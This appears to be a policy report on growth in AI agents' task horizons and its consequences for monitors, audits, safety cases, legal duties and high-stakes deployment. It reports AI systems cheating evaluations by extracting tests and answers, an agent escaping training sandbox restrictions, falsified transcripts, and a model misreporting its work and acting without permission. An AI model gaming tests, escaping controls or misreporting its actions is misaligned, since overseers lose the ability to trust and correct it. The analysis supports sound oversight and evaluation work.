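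METR pays skilled contractors to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

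AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter threshold of 80% success. It also limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, but this limit understates what the newest models can do.

If task length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months and 8-fold in a year. Published doubling times vary widely. In January, METR (2026) gave three estimates, depending on which years it included. The most recent estimate comes from METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

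| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 4.2-fold | 17-fold |
| METR's results at 80% success since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 2.7-fold | 7.2-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
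| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

A doubling time of four months, or 8-fold growth a year, is a reasonable middle value for planning. But the annual figures range from under 3-fold to 17-fold, so an auditor who plans for 8-fold growth could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

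### How reliable the trend is

METR's time-horizon estimates depend on which tasks are in the test. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, although the new estimates covered fewer of them. The long tasks matter most but have the weakest data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

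The strongest models also exceed the range that current tests can measure reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

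Measuring a time horizon also depends on the kind of monitoring that the measurement might help to plan. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so a monitor that missed some of them would have made the model look more capable.

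Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no substantive information, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other agents, and seldom carry a penalty for a mistake, whereas a single mistake by a payment agent can be expensive. These objections weaken any claim that an agent can replace a professional for a week. They cast less doubt on the trend, because AISI also found rapid growth using separate tasks and its own human timings. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 when AISI left out any one model.

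The 50% threshold is a bigger problem for high-stakes use. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8. A curve of the type METR fits gives the probability of success on a task of length *L* as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (L/40)^{k}}$$

The 80% horizon implies that *k* is about 0.86. The agent would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. If the curve kept its shape and task length doubled every four months, agents would need another 31 months to reach 99% on 40-hour tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, but for now that is an extrapolation.

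### How much work companies give to agents

The amount of work agents actually get matters more than the length of task they could do, and the clearest figures on it come from the AI companies. On 30 November 2026 AISI's leaders published a letter to the British prime minister that draws on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. That is roughly a twelve-fold rise in at most eleven months, or a doubling about every three months. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

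Under human supervision, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the company's research work substantially involved AI.

These companies are unusually keen users with free access to the newest models, so their figures are a poor guide to how quickly a bank or hospital will adopt agents. Many of the figures are also the developers' own estimates. But the figures do show what happens to supervision when adoption is fast. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a researcher could check half a day of agent work in 24 minutes, but checking six days of work every day would take nearly five hours a day. The researcher will probably check less of it or have another model check it.

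### What growth does to a test result

Suppose a company spends six months validating a monitor on tasks of up to two hours, about the longest its agent can handle. If that limit doubles every four months, the newest agents can handle tasks of nearly six hours when validation ends, and 16 hours by the next annual audit, a year after validation began. The monitor may still work on these longer tasks, but the company has no evidence that it does. Longer tasks produce longer logs, more of the harmful sequences are spread over many steps, and a judge model may fail to account for the user's original request.

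Task length measures ability, but misconduct also depends on how the model is inclined to behave and what its operator allows it to do, so an eightfold increase in task length over a year does not make an agent eight times as dangerous. GPT-6 Astra can do longer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but received about half as many flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. A payment agent that keeps paying the same invoices under the same limits may become safer with a better model.

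The number of harmful actions is the amount of work multiplied by the rate of harm. If a new model halves the rate while a company gives its agents twelve times as much work, the number of harmful actions rises six-fold. An operator who tracks only the rate will see an improvement, even though clerks have to deal with the consequences of more harmful actions.

A more capable agent could also do more harm if it misbehaved. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test called Zero Energy, in which an agent attacks the simulated network of a company with valuable research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, and that AISI's hardest test "was solved the first time we used it". GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The simulated company had no human defenders and OpenAI's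 usual safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. AISI still considers it a lower bound on what the models can do.

Retesting only when a vendor announces a new model would miss some changes in capability. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that a customer would have seen under the same model name. Only the later version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

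### Legal duties and company targets

Several legal duties will take effect while these capabilities grow. The last column of this table shows whether the relevant method had an agreed test by December 2026.

| Date | Duty or target | Agreed test method? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | Duty: providers in the EU mark AI-generated output | No agreed detection rate or test protocol |
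| Around the start of 2027 | Target: AISI publishes draft voluntary standards, including for monitoring | The drafts may propose one |
| 1 January 2027 | Duty: New York's RAISE Act applies to leading developers | None for whether a safeguard works well enough |
| January 2027 | Duty: large platforms in California keep and display provenance data | Yes for signed metadata, no for watermarks |
| Early and late 2027 | Target: AAL-3 and then AAL-4 audits become feasible | Still under research |
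| 2 December 2027 | Duty: the EU's high-risk rules, including live monitoring, apply to listed uses such as recruitment | No agreed measures |
| From 2028 | Duty: Illinois requires outside audits | No agreed criteria for passing |
| March 2028 | Target: OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | None |
| 2 August 2028 | Duty: the EU's high-risk rules apply to AI built into regulated products | No agreed measures |

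Signed metadata is the only duty in the table with an agreed test of whether the method works. Five of the six duties take effect in 2027 or later, but New York's and California's begin in January, which leaves standards bodies almost no time to prepare tests for those two. They have about a year before the EU's monitoring duties begin. If the length of tasks that agents can do doubles every four months, it would grow 8-fold in that year. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, then postponed it by 16 months. The delay gives providers and standards writers longer to prepare, but task length would grow 16-fold over the same period at that rate.

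A duty to monitor AI systems can be useful even without an agreed test of how well monitors work. A provider can keep logs, appoint someone to receive alerts and report incidents without knowing its monitor's true-positive rate. The lack of a test becomes a problem when a regulator has to decide whether the monitor is good enough. The systems companies build early may become the standard by default, because companies that have built one kind of system will resist a standard that requires another.

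OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance both deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If it meets that date, agents will be doing research on new models five months before the last of the EU's duties for high-risk AI applies.

### Research plans and standards

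Plans for closing the gap specify what to do more clearly than when to do it. Rao and colleagues list gaps and open questions in monitoring but don't set a schedule for addressing them. They quote a warning that standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year", and one participant in their workshops described how hard it is to adapt to vendors' rapid releases. Another asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools already on sale.

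NIST published the workshop findings in March 2026, ten months after the workshops ended. That is quick for a government standards agency, but if task length doubles every four months, it would grow more than five-fold in that time.

AISI's draft standards should appear sooner. They will cover monitoring of advanced models, the openness of automated research, and risk management, according to Inc. Russia. The draft will be only a first step, and companies will not have to follow it.

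For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a research programme to make the two highest assurance levels possible. Its main difficulty is what they call completeness, meaning that an auditor needs to know that the company has not left out anything important. Someone can switch off a safety feature or carry model weights out of a building on a memory stick, and neither leaves much trace. The priorities are:

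- confidential testing, in which auditors run tests without seeing the model and the company can't see the tests. Researchers have done this with a small language model, but the technique is too inefficient for the largest ones;
- proof of training, which would show what a company's computers had been used for and so limit the size of any secret model;
- change detection, for example with hardware that sends a little agreed information out of a data centre and lets nothing in;
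- fingerprinting, which might reveal through an ordinary API that a company had altered its model;
- attacks on all these mechanisms by independent teams, and mathematical proofs that parts of them work as intended.

Fingerprinting would be especially useful for comparing a tested system with a deployed one. But Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether outsiders could detect a change to a system's instructions or the classifiers around it. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers was a change of this kind.

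Only the assurance levels have target dates, and those dates depend on early investment. Brundage and colleagues also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic still pays Accenture, so the industry has made only partial progress.

They advise standards bodies to set fixed goals for audits but let the methods change. For example, a standard might require auditors to show what share of planted faults they find, but let them choose their tools. Such a standard would last longer than a list of approved tests, but it would make audits harder to compare unless someone kept the planted faults equally difficult as models improved.

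### What money can speed up

Some of this work goes faster with more people and computers. METR says that running its task suite on a new model should take about a day but usually takes one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. More reviewers and better software would shorten that. More resources would also speed up building test cases, trying monitors on them, and paying people to attack the results.

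Other work takes time whatever the budget:

| Work | How long it took | Growth in task length meanwhile, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Running METR's task suite on one model | 1–2 weeks | 4–8% |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.5-fold |
| Building AISI's Zero Energy test | 5 months | 2.4-fold |
| NIST's findings on monitoring, from the last workshop to publication | About 10 months | 5.7-fold |

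Field evidence takes time to collect. A company whose agent makes 500 payments a day needs 60 days to record the 30,000 payments without a failure that would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It could collect them sooner by pooling records with other companies that use the same agent. But more payments from the same two months won't show how the agent handles the end of the financial year, or a fraud that builds up over six months.

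Field evidence also goes out of date when the model changes. If the vendor replaces the model every two months, the company finishes collecting its 30,000 payments just as that evidence stops applying. Anthropic's internal models change at about that rate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so new models were arriving while METR was still studying the effects of earlier ones.

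Accreditation is slow for a similar reason. A training course for auditors might take months, but an accrediting body also needs to know whether the auditors are competent. It could test this fairly quickly with planted faults or paired audits, but to learn what auditors missed in real companies, it has to wait for the faults to cause trouble. An oversight body with the power to withdraw accreditation also needs a law, and extra funding can do little to speed that up.

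The slow parts of a validation limit what extra funding can achieve. Suppose a validation takes a year, with five months for building tests and seven for field trials. If more money cuts test building to two months, the validation still takes nine. The length of tasks that agents can complete then grows 4.8-fold during the validation instead of 8-fold, a worthwhile gain but not enough to keep up. To do much better, the company would have to start the field trials earlier, under close supervision and with small payments, or keep the same model for longer.

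### People and funding

In April 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit with the Audacious Project among its main donors. METR hasn't been able to measure every important model. An August copy of its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity.

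The same newspaper article puts spending on data centres and chips for AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Dividing METR's budget by this figure would give a misleading estimate of the share of AI spending that goes to safety. The spending figure covers buildings and equipment for training and running models, which will last for years and serve every use. METR is one outside organisation, and its budget excludes spending by AI companies' own safety teams, government institutes and university researchers.

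Audit costs are a better comparison. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid $5 million a year for an AAL-3 audit, the total would be $30 million, less than 0.02% of even $200 billion. The companies could still easily afford the audits at ten times the price.

Finding the auditors would be harder. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at all six companies would require 36 people, more than METR's whole staff in April, and Krell doubted that six were enough for one company. AISI, Apollo Research and others could supply some of the auditors, but many people with the right skills work for AI developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest training university researchers, including graduate students, to do parts of audits. They also want public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and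 how quickly it is growing, so that lawmakers don't require more audits than competent auditors can do.

Legal risk may keep auditors away from the systems that most need auditing. An audit firm is usually much smaller than the developer it examines, and it could be sued over lost sales or a fall in the share price after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. Developers could offer some of this protection in their contracts immediately, at almost no cost.

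### Can AI do the safety research?

AI systems already do some of this work, which could help if people are scarce. In AuditBench, an AI agent carried out 896 investigations with each of 13 set-ups. Even at one working day per investigation, a human auditor would need more than 50 years, and would remember the answers from earlier rounds. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts in six days.

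Evidence also suggests that AI speeds up research more generally. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

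The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long work would have taken without help. The gap between the two figures is also informative. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If *s* is 12, an overall gain of 1.9 would mean that AI was speeding up only about half of the work. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and only some employees used the newest model, but it shows how a large gain on some tasks can produce a modest gain overall.

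For safety research, it matters which tasks models can complete. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that need judgement as well as tasks that software can score. In one judgement task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

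The result is discouraging because designing evaluations is among this field's main needs. But it covers only one task, judged by the staff of one organisation, and models have often improved quickly at a task once developers found a way to train them on it. Such training may be harder here, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and nobody can quickly check whether a new evaluation will reveal an important fault. For now, AI can probably speed up running tests, writing monitoring software and reading logs much more than deciding what to test.

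The same tools also speed up the development of new models, which involves more of the tasks that AI does well. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that automated research could make capabilities advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. AISI's leaders say in their letter that they lack reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems. They also acknowledge that the acceleration is uncertain. Shortages of computing power or training data, or models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it.

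Even partial automation causes a problem for oversight. According to Inc. Russia, the letter says that if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. A developer could measure how many errors these systems miss by planting some in its own research code. People would still have to choose errors that resemble the ones worth worrying about, which takes the kind of judgement that METR's staff found lacking in the models.

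## Whether high-stakes use should wait for proven methods

Agents are spreading faster than anyone can validate the checks on them, so companies have to decide what to let agents do in the meantime. One view is that the riskiest uses should wait:

1. High-stakes use requires safeguards with known error rates.
2. Monitoring, auditing and watermarking mostly lack known error rates in the conditions where people use them.
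3. No other safeguard fills the gap.
4. Companies should therefore limit high-stakes use until somebody has proven these methods.

This conclusion is about high-stakes use, and whether developers should slow the training of stronger models is a separate question. Public debate often mixes the two, but an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is too broad. Suppose the payment agent can spend at most €5,000 a day and the bank enforces the limit. The company can't lose more than that in a day however bad the monitor is, so it may reasonably accept the risk without knowing the monitor's miss rate. A defender of the premise could rightly answer that this use is no longer high-stakes, but that means an operator can sometimes change the use instead of waiting for a better check. The premise holds where nobody can cap the loss or undo it.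 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly prioritizes risks that are severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria.

The second premise is true of the methods in general. OpenAI gives no miss rate for its live monitor, and AuditBench has no false-positive rate. But a company can plant bad invoices and measure how many its monitor catches, so it may meet the standard for its own payments long before anybody meets it for agents as a whole.

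Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. Spending limits and fixed lists of payees fill much of the gap for a payment agent. They don't help much with an agent that investigates network faults, because limits tight enough to make it safe would stop it from doing the work. Human approval is more flexible, but a tired clerk also misses things. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi expects competition to push companies to remove the human once the human no longer contributes anything. Sandboxes, sealed-off environments for running a model, failed at OpenAI in July and September 2026.

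The argument is therefore sound for open-ended tasks with uncapped losses, and weak for narrow tasks with strict limits.

### Degrees of use

"Wait" and "go ahead" are not the only choices. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment has many types and degrees, from access through an API to publishing a model's weights. A developer can switch off an API but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. For an operator, four arrangements matter most:

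| Arrangement | What limits the harm | What the operator needs to know first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Only the safeguards themselves | Error rates for the worst foreseeable use | A fault can affect every user at once |
| Staged release | A small number of users or actions | That it can survive a few failures | The next stage may differ from the last |
| Reversible actions only | Somebody can undo the damage | That errors come to light before the chance to undo them has passed | Nobody undoes an error that nobody notices |
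| Human approval | A person decides before the agent acts | How many bad actions approvers miss at a normal workload | Approvers tire, and managers want to save the cost |

Actions can usually be reversed only for a limited time. A bank may be able to recall a transfer in the first hour, but not after the fraudster has withdrawn the money. The monitor and the clerk still have to act before then, so relying on reversibility reduces the need for a good monitor but doesn't remove it.

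### Imperfect checks and human error

If a monitor catches half of all improper payments, but managers trust it enough to triple the agent's work, the number of improper payments that get through rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Critics of waiting point out that such a monitor is better than none, which is true if everything else stays the same.

They also argue that an AI agent's error rate should be compared with that of the people it would replace. In an invented example, clerks make one improper payment in 1,000 and the agent makes one in 5,000. Replacing the clerks would prevent most improper payments even without a monitor, so a company that waited for perfection would be choosing the worse option.

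This objection is good where errors are frequent and small, because a company can measure the error rates of both the agent and the clerks. About 3,000 payments without an error would support the claim that the agent makes fewer errors than the clerks. The objection is weaker for rare disasters, because an average does not show how errors cluster. Clerks at fifty companies make different mistakes on different days, but fifty copies of one agent may all obey the same hidden instruction, so a fraudster who finds the right wording could rob every company in an afternoon.

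### Layers of protection and the release of Astra

Another objection is that no single safeguard has to be proven if several work together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layered safeguards, including alignment (training a model to act as people intend), monitoring and sandboxing. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitors during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access.

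An incident on 20 September 2026 supports using layered safeguards. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, so one layer caught what another had let through. But the run continued for about two and a half hours more, well past the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule gives responders to rule out a false alarm. Layers may also fail together, as correlated monitors do.

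OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but released it on the judgment that it was better aligned. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. It also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. In August, it put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity.

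The trade can make sense. If a share *b* of actions is harmful and the monitor catches a share *t* of them, the share that gets through is

$$b\,(1-t)$$

Suppose a new model halves *b*. Users are still better off as long as the monitor's miss rate, 1 − *t*, less than doubles. If the monitor used to catch 60% of harmful actions, the gain would disappear only when that rate fell to 20%. If it used to catch 95%, a fall to 90% would be enough. OpenAI's argument is therefore more fragile the better its monitor was to begin with. Outsiders can't judge how fragile it is without live detection rates for both models. Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned also comes from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so the evidence for alignment is not independent of the monitoring.

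Davies and Bearman suggest that OpenAI's concern for its reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability, because the company released the model despite heavy scrutiny of its disclosure.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more prone to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Jain told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The new model was less lazy than earlier ones.

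The decision shows that pre-release tests can stop a release even when the error rates of some methods are unknown. Together with the Astra decision, it also suggests that OpenAI in practice treats alignment tests as a condition of release and monitorability tests as a warning. OpenAI accepted a fall in monitorability when alignment improved, but held a model back when alignment got worse.

This case is limited evidence for two reasons. First, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so a model that merely matched the predecessor might have passed, and nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra is fit to pay suppliers unsupervised. Second, according to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favored the decision, so we can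 infer little about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

### Evidence that comes only from use

Some failures appear only when people start using a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks, which the company gave to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

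A rule against any use before full proof would have prevented OpenAI from learning this. But the episode supports staged use more than full release, because OpenAI kept access small and could withdraw it. How fast the stages can grow depends on how many failures the operator can tolerate. After *n* actions without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If the next stage has *k* times as many actions, the expected number of failures at that limit is

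$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k$$

A stage twice as large as the last could therefore bring six failures, however long the clean record. That may be acceptable for small refunds. Keeping the figure below 0.01 would require the next stage to be 300 times smaller than the last, so use could not expand. For errors that must never happen, a clean record at one stage alone can't justify a larger one. The operator needs another reason to expect safety, such as a limit that makes the error impossible.

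### Safety cases before training

A safety case can combine such reasons into a structured argument, which auditors would check at AAL-2 and above. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying the idea earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company had taken a similar step in August, keeping its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment and had checked its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

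The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes, and stop a run if the model recognised tests more often than a set limit. The automated graders that reward a model would not see its chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning. Developers would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would address the falsified records that METR found after the Hugging Face incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers could each veto a run, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

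The automatic pause and the vetoes are the strongest parts of the guidelines, because the training run stops by default when people are unsure or absent. The evidence requirements are looser. The guidelines require live monitoring with high recall (the true-positive rate), but the published accounts give no figure. The people with vetoes work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

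OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. A safety case can reveal gaps in the evidence, but if it depends on a monitor catching sabotage, somebody still has to measure how much sabotage the monitor catches.

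### The cost of delay

Delay costs money and may hand the lead to less careful developers. Developers accepted these drawbacks in their early safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how they set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in such a case. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

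Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but that the industry had to slow down enough to proceed safely. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considers a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, although one day's price is weak evidence.

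A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, as the February revision shows. Amodei wants binding rules for this reason. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

Others reject a general slowdown. President Trump has called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", pointed to the economic benefits of the AI boom, and argued that strict rules could let China catch up. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told CBS News that some caution is warranted, but that the warnings are "becoming a panic" and companies should manage the risks themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according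 to ETV Bharat. Some critics also fear that tighter rules would entrench the largest companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

These objections apply much more to training AI systems than to using them. A hospital that waits a year before letting an agent change prescriptions gives no advantage to a Chinese developer. The hospital does lose any benefit the agent would have brought that year, and if many customers waited, developers would lose revenue. But if customers held off only on products that lacked evidence, the more careful developers would gain.

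### Where the sides differ

People disagree partly over whether developers must prove that a system is safe or critics must prove that it is dangerous. Suppose an agent completes 500 test payments without an error. Its error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The test doesn't show that the agent is safe enough for large payments or that it is dangerous, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses the argument.

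The leading developers accept the burden of proof in principle but disagree about enforcement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal law, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would require the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models but not let it approve or block them. Anthropic's draft bill, discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, would go further by letting the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards,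 supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. The government would still have to make the case against a model. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, regardless of any proof of safety, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

People also disagree about how severe and reversible the harm would be, which greatly changes how much evidence is needed. Suppose the payment agent would save €300,000 over six months while making 60,000 payments. If an error costs €10,000, the agent is worth using as long as it makes fewer than 30 errors, or one in 2,000 payments. About 6,000 test payments without an error would support that. If an error could cost €30 million, the acceptable rate falls to one in 6 million, and the company would need 18 million error-free tests.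 Whether the call to wait seems excessive or obvious therefore depends on which error a person has in mind. Even OpenAI accepts waiting in the most extreme case. It says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can show that these methods are ready before they are used. OpenAI wants the first threshold in its November proposal to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which would make monitoring, one of the disputed methods, a condition of further progress. It would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between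 companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Amodei would instead allow time for testing by legally requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. That is long enough for METR to run its usual task suite, but METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Neither waiting period would reveal a fault that appears only after six months of real payments.
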